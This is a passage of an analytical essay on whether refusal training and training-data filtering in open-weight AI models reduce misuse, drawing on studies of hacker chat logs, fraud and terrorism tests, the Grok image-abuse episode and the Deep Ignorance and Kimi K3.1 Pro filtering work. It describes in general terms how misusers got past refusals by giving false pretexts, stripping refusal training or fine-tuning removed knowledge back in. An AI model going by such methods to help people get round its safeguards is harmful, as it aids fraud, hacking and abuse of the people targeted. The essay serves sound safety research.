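Forum posts are imperfect evidence about crime. Someone with a profitable method has reason to keep it secret, and the study doesn't cover invitation-only groups or the most capable attackers. Hughes and colleagues reply that a real breakthrough would have produced a market in tools and services, as earlier ones did, and they found no such market. Their data also end before the release of GLM-5.3, so the complaints about weak offline models are about older models.

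### Chat logs that hackers exposed

A study of hackers' own records was much less favourable to guardrails. *Keep going bro you've got this*, published by the security company Cisco Talos in August 2026, draws on prompt histories and related files that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. The files came from computers running AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* describes the models involved as mostly closed.

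Most of the hackers got the models to comply, and Cisco Talos found no sophisticated methods. Often they only had to lie about the purpose of the work. Hacking is a difficult subject for refusal training because security professionals need much of the same help for legitimate work. Nick Biasini, a technical leader at Cisco Talos, acknowledged this to Axios but said he had hoped for more protection, and he advised companies not to trust model guardrails.

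Some refusals came too late. One person who knew little about programming got a model to build a tool for denial-of-service attacks by describing it as a test of his own network. The model began refusing as his requests made the real purpose clearer, and it continued to refuse, but he already had the basic tool. He also seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that he could use in an attack. The later refusals still made his work harder, because he had to argue for each repair.

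Other refusals held. A model wouldn't run an attack program against a working website or create a form for stealing login details, although it helped the same person with several other attacks.

Cisco Talos also documented a case of substitution. A Spanish-speaking hacker wanted to find weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. A model with guardrails refused to help, and he spent a long time trying to persuade it before switching to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. In at least one attack, his AI agent copied an app's database of records on more than 1,300 users.

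We can't tell from these logs how common that is. Someone who gave up after the first refusal would have left little for Cisco Talos to find, just as people deterred by smaller paracetamol packs never reached the hospitals where researchers interviewed patients. The logs also come only from hackers who carelessly exposed them.

Differences in who was studied may explain most of the disagreement with Hughes and colleagues. The forums attract many beginners, including people who try something once and complain that it didn't work. Cisco Talos mostly studied people who were already running an operation and had a reason to persist. The forum study is therefore better evidence about casual misusers, and the logs about persistent ones.

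The two studies agree that skill affects how much misusers gain from a model. According to Cisco Talos, novices could produce malicious programs that technically worked, but they struggled to fix or improve them. Experienced hackers gained far more. If that pattern holds generally, refusals are most likely to stop the people who would have done the least damage with the model's help.

### Novices with biology questions

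The same question matters more in biology, where a single misuser could do enormous harm. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments a set of difficult problems whose solutions biologists could use for good or harm. They did all the work on a computer and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Participants worked either with several AI models or with only the internet. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between the two conditions, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience did coding tasks in one condition or the other.

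Access to AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four question sets that both groups attempted. The models were mostly closed and included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

Of the participants with AI access, 89.6 percent did not indicate that the safeguards were difficult to overcome. Zhang and colleagues concluded that current safeguards hardly reduce this kind of use.

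The 89.6 percent figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. It comes from an analysis, done with help from AI models, of what participants wrote while working. Someone who met a refusal and switched to another model might not have mentioned it. The questions also came from standard test sets, so many of them may have given the models no reason to refuse, and a participant who never met a refusal would count among the 89.6 percent.

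The participants also differed from casual misusers. Many were staff paid by the hour, which gave them a reason to keep going, and some had tested AI models before. They could also choose between models, so a refusal from one probably hindered them very little.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible but wrong answer might obstruct a determined person more than a refusal, because someone who is refused knows to look elsewhere. They didn't give any participants deliberately wrong answers to test this. About half of the participants with AI expressed uncertainty when models disagreed, so some might have noticed such a deception.

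### How much help refusals withhold

If a refusing model gives almost as much help as one with its refusal training removed, it hardly matters what people do after a refusal. The UK government's AI Security Institute measured this difference in help in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 models on romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of company bosses.

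Each test consisted of 12 requests in a fixed order, two for each of six stages of the crime, from planning to carrying it out on a larger scale. One version stated the criminal purpose openly, and another made each request sound legitimate. The tests produced 20,088 evaluations. An AI model graded each response from 1 to 6 on two scales that the researchers had developed with law enforcement and policy experts. A 4 on the first scale meant that the response contained material a criminal could use immediately, and a 4 on the second meant that it contained detailed guidance usually found only in specialised communities.

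| Models | Responses with ready-to-use material | Responses with detailed guidance |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 models | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| The two stripped models | 22.5% | 10.7% |

The stripped models produced ready-to-use material about four times as often as the models overall. The gap between stripped and unstripped models is a little larger, because the overall figure includes the stripped ones. Still, more than three-quarters of the stripped models' responses contained nothing a criminal could use immediately. The two stripped models were fairly small (8 billion and 24 billion parameters), and a more capable one would probably have done better.

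The difference in detailed guidance was much smaller. When the requests sounded legitimate, Mistral Medium with its ordinary safeguards scored higher on this measure than the stripped 8-billion-parameter model. A stripped model may answer a request but lack the capability to give useful help.

It is also hard to say how much of the difference came from removing refusals. Mai and colleagues did not test the original version of either stripped model, though they did test a later version of one. They were therefore comparing different models, most of them closed, that varied in ability as well as in refusals.

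Rewording requests to sound legitimate had a large effect, raising the average score across all the models by 0.86 points for ready-to-use material and 1.20 points for information, but scores stayed low. The researchers also tried simple general-purpose bypasses, though not advanced ones, and found no detectable difference.

The stripped models still showed traces of their safety training. One invented backstories for fake dating profiles when asked, then advised the user to be honest and authentic.

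Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, ran a pilot test in 2026 on 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. It graded nearly 2,500 responses to requests for help with terrorism, each made as a single question with no follow-up. The models complied 17 percent of the time when the request stated a harmful purpose, and 42 percent of the time when the same request was presented as research.

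Two models with their refusal training removed complied with 89 percent and 100 percent of requests. The pilot also included the ordinary versions of both, which brings it closer to a fair comparison than the fraud study. The two safest models were Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, which is open-weight, so refusal training can evidently work about as well on an open-weight model as on a closed one until somebody removes it.

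These results suggest roughly how well refusals would work against different people. Someone who asks bluntly and stops at the first refusal would usually get nothing from an ordinary model. Someone who offers an excuse would get answers much more often, and someone using a model with its refusal training removed would rarely be refused. But the tests only measure how often models answer, and many people who get an answer would never have carried out the crime.

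### The Grok episode

The largest recent case of casual misuse involved images and a closed model. In December 2025, the AI company xAI let its chatbot Grok edit images on the social network X. Anyone could reply to a photo of a real person and publicly ask Grok to undress or sexualise them.

People could already make such images in other ways. Hughes and colleagues found a forum seller who offered them for $1 each in 2023. But Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that someone previously had to find a tool, upload a photo, generate the image and post it somewhere else. Grok reduced these steps to one public reply.

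Grok posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over 24 hours in early January, according to an analysis cited in Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok had publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that there were about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children.

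Ease of use was probably not the only cause. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the flood began on 31 December, after Elon Musk, who owns X, shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. His post showed a huge audience what the feature could do, much as the TikTok videos showed people how to steal a Kia.

X introduced its first restrictions on 8 or 9 January, when it limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced technical measures to stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing. Several groups sampled Grok's output on X before or after these changes.

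| Period | Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December to 1 January | AI Forensics | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% of 20,000 images |
| 11 days around the new year | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images of adults or children | 65% of 20,000 images |
| 13 to 14 January | AI Forensics | Images of people in minimal attire | Below 10% |
| 19 February to 27 March | Fontana and colleagues | Conversations in which a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied | About 3% of 50,041 conversations |

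Only the two figures from AI Forensics, a European non-profit, measure the same thing. The first comes from its *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) and the second from an update. By these figures, the share of such images fell by more than four-fifths in about two weeks. The number of such images probably fell further, since fewer people could use the feature once X began charging for it.

The table doesn't establish a fall from 65 percent to 3 percent. Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition and had no earlier data of their own, so they say they can't tell whether the abuse became more or less common.

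The early drop is good evidence that restrictions quickly reduced this abuse on X, but we can't tell from it which restriction mattered. The share was already below 10 percent when X announced its technical measures. X may have introduced some of them earlier, or the charge may have deterred people who had been making images for fun. Paying also gives X a record of who the user is, which may have discouraged some people. Public anger and government investigations were also growing over the same two weeks.

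Some users carried on after the restrictions. Fontana and colleagues found 1,526 conversations in which Grok complied, involving 839 users. The 170 users who appeared more than once accounted for 56 percent of these conversations, and the nine most active accounted for 20 percent. We would expect this concentration if the restrictions had turned away casual misusers and left the persistent ones, but without earlier data we can't know whether use was less concentrated before. The study also covered only a sample of conversations, so some people who appeared once may have made many more requests.

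The restrictions also had gaps. AI Forensics reported that Grok's own website and app could produce far more explicit images than Grok on X. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) describes a mid-January analysis in which most of the user-generated content from Grok depicted nudity or sexual activity, though this content did not necessarily show real people. *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (OECD, 2026) summarises Reuters investigations that found Grok was still making sexualised images of people without their consent.

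None of these counts tracked the people who stopped using Grok on X, so nobody knows how many moved to its app or to another tool. Fontana and colleagues cite a study that found a new American law had not reduced activity on three forums devoted to making such images. Members of those forums had sought out a community, so they were probably more persistent than the average person who tried to make the images on X.

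The episode supports the claim that small obstacles matter. People made millions of these images within days of the feature becoming free, public and well known, although other tools had existed for years. But xAI could change Grok for everyone after the abuse began, and users had no way to undo the change. The developer of an open-weight image model can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

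### Open-weight image models on a hosting site

People who want such images don't need to run an open-weight model themselves. Hugging Face also hosts "Spaces", demonstrations that let anyone use a model in a web browser, many of them for free. In *Unmoderated by Design*, written for AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tested how easily people could use Spaces to undress someone in a photo.

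They first collected popular Spaces for 14 kinds of task and had an AI model review the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3 percent of these checked the output for explicit content, and none checked the user's request or photo. The researchers then gave the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces a plain request to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, and seven complied.

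These results suggest that, at least for images, classifiers on hosted models are still too rare to make refusals matter less in the way the LessWrong commenter thought they might. They also mean that a refusal from one of the other two models would add very little friction, because the user could open another Space.

Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces to find out what people wanted from these tools. They didn't advertise them as sexual, and the Spaces returned an error message instead of an image. In one week they recorded 1,081 different requests. An AI model classed 73 percent of them as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83 percent (about 61 percent of all requests) were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photo, and 6.7 percent targeted a minor.

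Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73 percent a lower bound for Spaces of this kind, since theirs weren't marketed for sexual content. But the figure might also be too high. Every request failed, so someone determined to get an image might have submitted several versions, while someone who wanted to remove a background might have tried once and left. The researchers deliberately collected no information that could identify users, so they couldn't count people. It is also unclear how many of the photos showed real people.

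Even with these doubts, demand for sexual images was clearly high on a site where few tools refused to make them. The study doesn't show whether demand was lower where tools did refuse, because it didn't include any such Spaces of its own. An EU ban on AI systems designed to make these images began to apply on 2 December 2026, too recently for anyone to have measured its effect.

### The comparison nobody has made

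No study has compared the real harm people do with two open-weight models that differ only in whether they were trained to refuse. The closest evidence is a test by Tech Against Terrorism, which compared models stripped of their safeguards with the ordinary versions. The test measured only what the models would write.

Mai and colleagues note that reports of AI-assisted crime rarely specify which model the criminal used or how its safeguards performed. Without that information, nobody can compare how many crimes are committed with different models.

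An interrupted time series would also be difficult. Soon after a capable model's release, somebody usually publishes a copy with the refusal training removed, so there is hardly any time when only the refusing version is available. Comparing developers who train their models to refuse with developers who don't would be hard too, because their models also differ in ability, popularity and ease of use.

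Nobody has measured what share of harmful acts refusals prevent on open-weight models, or how many of the people they stop go on to use a model whose refusal training has been removed.

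## Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by leaving it out of the training data, instead of relying on refusals. The gas industry did something similar when it took the carbon monoxide out of household gas. A model that never learned how to do something can't explain it from memory, however cleverly someone words the request.

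Filtering and testing usually go like this:

1. The developer picks a subject to exclude and searches the training data for documents about it. There may be hundreds of millions of documents, so keyword searches and small AI classifiers do most of the work.
2. The developer leaves those documents out and trains the model on the rest.
3. Researchers test whether the model lacks the dangerous knowledge and has kept its other abilities.
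4. They train the model further on the excluded subject, as a misuser might, and measure how much of this training brings the knowledge back.

With an open-weight model the last step matters most, because anyone who downloads the weights can do the same.

Filtering works best before pretraining, the long first stage in which a model picks up most of its knowledge. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer may discover only at the end of an expensive training run that the filter didn't work, and may then have to start again.

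### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test, in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological weapons. For safety, they tested the models on "proxy" knowledge, meaning biology close to what a weapon-maker would need but fairly harmless in itself.

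Their filter had two stages. The first searched for terms from a list that an AI model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. More than 90 percent of the training documents passed this stage. A small classifier then read the rest and decided which to drop. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped all the documents caught by the keyword search, 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

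The standard multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded questions that other models could guess, and also ran a version that hid the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers saw no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

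The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the excluded subject for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining. Those safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps.

Filtering also held up better under fine-tuning on harmless data. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles how a trained model processes a subject, but it taught the filtered models nothing about biological weapons. Many people fine-tune open-weight models for legitimate purposes and could easily undo a weaker safeguard by accident.

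Filtering did not stop models from using information supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood both fine-tuning and a summary in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little for someone who can find the right paper. That is true of these questions, which they designed to be trivial for anyone who has the summary. It is probably less true of a task that requires combining dozens of papers, where a capable model could save a novice a lot of work.

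A 6.9-billion-parameter model is also a poor guide to how well the best models could fill gaps in their knowledge. The researchers trained their models only until the unfiltered one answered half of the standard questions correctly. A much stronger model might infer some of the missing facts from the general biology it had learned, which Casper and colleagues list as an open question.

### The cost of putting knowledge back

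*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing for one fine-tuning run like those in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $50. Fully restoring the filtered knowledge may cost more, since O'Brien and colleagues describe their *Deep Ignorance* models as still resistant after that much training. But they admit that 10,000 steps is not a lot, because someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to run thousands.

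Removing refusals from a model of the same size would cost even less. Filtering therefore multiplies the computing cost by more than ten, but the starting figure is close to nothing. (The $1,200 estimate for removing GLM-5.3's refusals isn't a fair comparison, because that model is far larger.)

Finding training material may be harder. Someone undoing a filter has to collect accurate material on the excluded subject, which someone removing refusals doesn't need. The people with the expertise to collect it are the ones who least need the model's help. The collection that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to produce, although that figure includes the test questions. They suggest that someone misusing the model might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get help from experts, and that actual dangerous material could be harder to assemble than the proxy material they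 used.

However, only one person has to restore the knowledge, and everyone else could then download that model, as they do today with models stripped of refusals. Restored copies would probably be rarer, because many people strip refusals so that a model will answer ordinary requests, and they would have no reason to teach it about pathogens. This is a better argument for filtering than the extra computing needed to undo it, but it depends on what people want to share, which the experiments don't measure.

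More recent studies disagree about how much protection filtering gives. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They tested removing individual words and phrases as well as whole documents, since a document mostly about something else can contain a few sentences of medicine. Removing words and phrases left their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with 1/30 of the computing.

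They also compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much text after word-level filtering as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. *Deep Ignorance* also filtered whole documents and found a more than tenfold advantage over safeguards added later. The studies used different subjects, model sizes and comparison techniques, so it isn't clear which result is more typical. The smaller advantage is a reason not to assume that other filters will hold up as well as the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

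A developer may be able to do better than filtering alone by also actively suppressing the knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical text from the training data, then interspersed ordinary training steps with steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. Bringing a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way up to an unfiltered model's performance took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. A misuser with enough medical text could still reach that performance.

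The result for specialised biology models is more discouraging. Maiwald and colleagues trained models on protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and left out viral proteins. The omission made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed how well they predicted others. The loss was greater in larger models, but most of it came from a single family of viruses. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, and cost $47 to $79 for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. Developers usually publish the weights of such models, and scientists share large databases of protein sequences, so finding the training data is much less of an obstacle to undoing the filtering.

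### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Those experiments used small models. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to remove hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot had noticed that the model got steadily better at attacking software as training continued. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security-related text in a middle stage of training and to security exercises in a later stage, where the model practises tasks and learns from the results. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming exercises.

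Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test, in which the model has to take control of real software with a recently disclosed flaw. The model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
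| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The two versions of K3.1 Pro make an unusually useful comparison because they differ mainly in whether Moonshot removed the material. Removing it doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the released version could still do most of what the uncut one could, and it lost only about a sixth of the model's gain over K3. Few misusers would therefore have a reason to restore the missing knowledge.

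According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By Moonshot's own figures, the cuts kept K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's model in cyber capability, while the uncut version would have beaten it. This limits how much harm the cuts could prevent, since a hacker could use DeepSeek's stronger model instead.

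K3.1 Pro is also a weaker test of filtering than *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more training on top, so the company didn't train it from scratch on filtered text. Anything K3 had learned about hacking predated the filtering, and filtering from the beginning might have kept out more of that knowledge.

It might not have removed much more, though, because hacking skill draws heavily on ordinary programming. A model that can find an error in unfamiliar code and work out what the error allows can help someone fix or exploit it. Maier notes that nobody set out to train the model to hack. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect their own software, which requires much the same skill.

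O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works on precise facts that come from a small part of the training data, such as knowledge of a particular pathogen. They contrast these with general tendencies, such as producing abusive text, which filtering doesn't reliably prevent. Results vary even for scientific facts. Casper and colleagues cite work in which filtering had little effect on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and another study in which it failed for narrow scientific topics. They add that developers rarely publish how much they filtered, so outsiders can't easily work out why some attempts succeed and others fail.

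Householders could still cook with gas that contained no carbon monoxide, but a model without the skills that hackers use would be much worse at programming.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested K3.1 Pro after Moonshot published the weights. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro attacked three simulated computer networks about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which was released in June. Neither model completed the hardest network, but no open-weight model had reached that level before. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) reports that a successful attack cost about $42 and that AISI ran the model through an online service instead of downloading it.

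AISI had no version trained on unfiltered data to compare, so its test can't show how much the filtering achieved. It does show that the released model is good at hacking. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July K3 scored 32.2 percent on a government test where leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. A few months of further training then added far more ability than the filtering removed.

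### Filtering and refusals together

Faisal reports that K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks. A casual misuser who wanted help with an attack might therefore have faced no obstacle and got help from a model only slightly less skilled than it could have been. For hacking, refusals would probably have deterred more of these people than the filtering did, at least until they found a copy with the refusal training removed.

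The comparison comes out differently for a subject that a filter can remove more thoroughly. Rewording a request gets past many refusals, but it can't produce facts that the model never learned. The filtered models in Rathi and Radford's study sometimes answered medical questions with repetitive nonsense and sometimes with fluent but completely false statements. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a plausible wrong answer might delay a misuser longer than a refusal would. It can also mislead someone with an innocent question, so a developer has good reason to want a filtered model to refuse as well.

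Some researchers had worried that a model might need to understand a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained on data with medical words removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the ordinary ones. The model trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer can therefore combine filtering with refusal training, but a crude filter may make the refusals less accurate.

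Catalytic converters were fitted only to new cars, and similarly, neither safeguard changes the unfiltered models people have already downloaded. Someone who gets nothing useful from a filtered model can go back to an older one that was trained on the subject, and loses only whatever the newer model does better.

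## Which harms the evidence carries over to

Filtering can keep some facts out of a model, but for many kinds of misuse refusal training is still the main safeguard that stays with the weights. How much harm it prevents probably depends on the kind of harm. In other fields, safeguards that people could get round worked best under five conditions:

1. The intention was brief or weak. Half of the Oxford patients interviewed after larger paracetamol overdoses had acted within an hour of first seriously thinking about it.
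2. The alternatives were less harmful or less convenient. The OxyContin pill that was harder to crush didn't clearly save lives, because people could move to heroin or generic pills.
3. Most of the available targets carried the safeguard. West Germany had steering locks on its whole car fleet within a year, while thieves in London could still choose from some 1.2 million cars without one.
4. The bypass did not spread. Thefts of Hyundais and Kias soared after videos showed people how to steal them.
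5. A few persistent people did not do most of the harm. Patients who went out to buy paracetamol for an overdose were a minority, but they took about twice as many tablets as those who used what was at home.

Nobody has tested these conditions as a set, and a safeguard can help without meeting all of them. They overlap when applied to AI, because another model is one of the alternatives. In the table below, "alternatives" therefore means ways of doing the harm without AI. The next two rows cover models that never refused and models whose refusal training somebody has removed.

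"Measured" means researchers have observed the thing directly, either in people who do this harm or in the tools they could use. "Inferred" means the judgement rests on a laboratory test or evidence from a different setting.

| Condition | Self-harm during a crisis | Sexual image abuse and harassment | Fraud and low-skill hacking | Mass-casualty attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention is brief or weak | Often true (measured) | True of many people (inferred) | True of many beginners (inferred) | Unknown |
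| Alternatives are less harmful or less convenient | Unknown | Mostly true (inferred) | False for many beginners, who have ready-made tools (measured) | Probably true for biological weapons (inferred) |
| Most models refuse | Probably true of chatbots (inferred) | False on the one hosting site tested (measured) | Uneven, and worst for hacking (measured) | Mostly true of blunt requests, less so of "research" (measured) |
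| Bypass does not spread | Stripped copies are easy to find (measured), but use in a crisis is unknown | Probably false (inferred) | False (measured) | False for the copies (measured), but use by attackers is unknown |
| Persistent people do not do most of the harm | Probably true (inferred) | Partly false on X after its restrictions (measured), otherwise unknown | Probably false (inferred) | Probably false (inferred) |

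### How the four harms differ

Self-harm during a crisis most closely resembles the cases where small obstacles saved lives. The urge may pass quickly, and each person mostly endangers only themselves, so a handful of persistent people can't account for nearly all the deaths. Someone in distress also seems unlikely to look for a model with its refusal training removed, though nobody has checked.

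It is doubtful that these people need a model's help. Most of the overdose patients surveyed in Oxford in 2022 had used only tablets that were already at home. Smaller packs would have left them with fewer tablets, which a model's refusal cannot do. A refusal could still save a life if the model's answer would have led the person to something deadlier.

A refusal that comes with an offer of help might also work by interrupting the person. In the nearest experiment, messages encouraging men to seek help turned many of them away from a pornography site. This is encouraging, but the men had been browsing a bodybuilding site, and someone who is suicidal is in a very different state.

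The Grok episode is good evidence that many people will commit sexual image abuse when it takes one public reply but won't when it takes several steps. An image made by a casual user may also hurt the person in it about as much as one made by a persistent user. If so, preventing a casual attempt prevents nearly as much harm as preventing a persistent one, which isn't true of hacking. Persistent users still do more harm in total because they make more images, as Grok's repeat users did after X's restrictions.

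The main weakness is that too few models refuse. Most of the models tested behind popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face undressed a person on request. Training one image model to refuse would mostly send users to other models, just as steering locks in Britain in 1973 mostly sent thieves to other cars. To prevent this, all the popular tools would have to refuse, or the sites that host them would have to check requests.

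Some people would continue even then. Hughes and colleagues distinguish models that anyone can use for abuse as released from models that specialists adapt with some effort. They cite research that found communities sharing child sexual abuse material were already retraining models to get around restrictions, using a method that runs on ordinary home computers.

The evidence carries over to fraud and low-skill hacking less well than one might expect. Beginners give up easily, but a model adds little to the scripts they can already download. Skilled hackers gain more from a model and are more likely to persist after a refusal. Refusals are also unreliable here, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the hacking tasks that AISI gave it.

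Refusals are slightly more likely to reduce fraud. Hughes and colleagues found that people on the forums used AI mainly for small frauds and get-rich-quick schemes rather than hacking. Each victim or web page brings in very little, so these schemes make money only at scale, and a little extra work per attempt could make one unprofitable. The researchers think guardrails have helped to prevent large-scale automation in this way. But their evidence comes mostly from closed models, where a fraudster has to keep finding new bypasses. Once he has an open-weight model running with its refusals removed, he can send thousands of messages without any further work to get around them. Ordinary models also wouldn't refuse much of the work, such as writing filler text for websites.

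The evidence carries over least to mass-casualty attacks. No study of people who asked a model for help with such an attack has tested the LessWrong commenter's guess that most would-be attackers are incompetent and half-hearted, though it may be right. Building a biological weapon probably takes months of difficult work, so someone who gives up after one refusal would probably have given up later anyway. Refusals may therefore mostly stop people who would have failed. This reasoning is weaker for simpler attacks, which a person can carry out before losing interest.

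Refusals may still withhold useful help. The biology study found that AI helps novices more than the internet alone does. Ordinary models also refuse most direct requests for help with terrorism, while models whose refusal training has been removed rarely do.

Hardware may be a better obstacle for now. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. They therefore expect well-resourced groups to pose most of the risk from these models. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. Hosted services weaken this obstacle when they sell access to models with their safeguards removed, because the customer doesn't need the hardware to run them.

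Mass-casualty attacks are so rare that even if refusals prevented half of them, several years of figures could look much the same as before.

### Two groups of misusers

An invented example shows why it matters who does the harm. Suppose there are 9,500 casual misusers who would each cause 1 unit of harm and 500 persistent ones who would each cause 40. Refusals stop 60 percent of the casual misusers and 5 percent of the persistent ones, and everyone they stop gives up for good. Later, copies of the model with the refusal training removed become easy to use, and refusals then stop only 15 percent of the casual misusers and none of the persistent ones.

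| | Casual | Persistent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, each making one attempt | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Harm with no refusals | 9,500 | 20,000 | 29,500 |
| Attempts stopped at first | 5,700 | 25 | 5,725 (57%) |
| Harm prevented at first | 5,700 | 1,000 | 6,700 (23%) |
| Attempts stopped once copies are easy to use | 1,425 | 0 | 1,425 (14%) |
| Harm prevented once copies are easy to use | 1,425 | 0 | 1,425 (5%) |

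At first the refusals stop more than half of the attempts but prevent less than a quarter of the harm. Persistent misusers are 5 percent of the people but would do 68 percent of the harm. If refusals stopped every casual misuser and no persistent ones, they would prevent only 32 percent of the harm.

The result depends heavily on how much harm each persistent misuser does. With 4 units each instead of 40, the original refusals would prevent 50 percent of the harm. With 400 units each, they would prevent 7 percent. They stop 57 percent of attempts in every case, so even a developer who could count the stopped attempts would not know how much harm the refusals prevented.

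The example also leaves out switching to other methods. If half of the 5,700 casual misusers switched and did the same harm, refusals would at first prevent 13 percent of the harm instead of 23 percent.

Nobody has measured any of these inputs for open-weight models: how many people are in each group, how much harm they would do, what share of each group refusals stop, and how many of those people switch. We also don't know how quickly refusals lose their effect as stripped copies become easier to use. Tests can show how often a model answers a harmful request, but the example depends on what people do after the model refuses.

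Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what forum sellers charge for fake nude images as an indirect measure. Sellers can charge for these only if customers find it hard to make their own, so a falling price might mean that guardrails have stopped mattering. The price could also fall because of cheaper computing or more competition between sellers, but it is public, unlike most of the other inputs.

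### Are removable refusals worth having?

The best argument for refusals is that most people make very little effort. Warnings that took one click to dismiss turned many men away from a pornography site, and nearly half of the Beijing students offered a free tool for getting round censorship never activated it. If people who might misuse AI behave similarly, a refusal can stop many of them even though a copy of the model with refusals removed is easy to find. This argument holds even if refusals stop no terrorists. In the example, they still prevent 6,700 units of harm, and the developer has to train them only once.

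The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* makes a similar case for the content filters that some developers release alongside their open-weight models. It acknowledges that a user can trivially disable these filters, but says they are useful against unsophisticated misusers and accidental harm. Companies that build products on the model can also adopt them. Unlike the filters, refusals stay in the weights when someone copies the model without the extra software. Tse and colleagues call safety training the only mitigation that still applies once a developer has published the weights. That goes a little too far, since a model trained on filtered data also keeps the gaps in its knowledge until somebody fills them.

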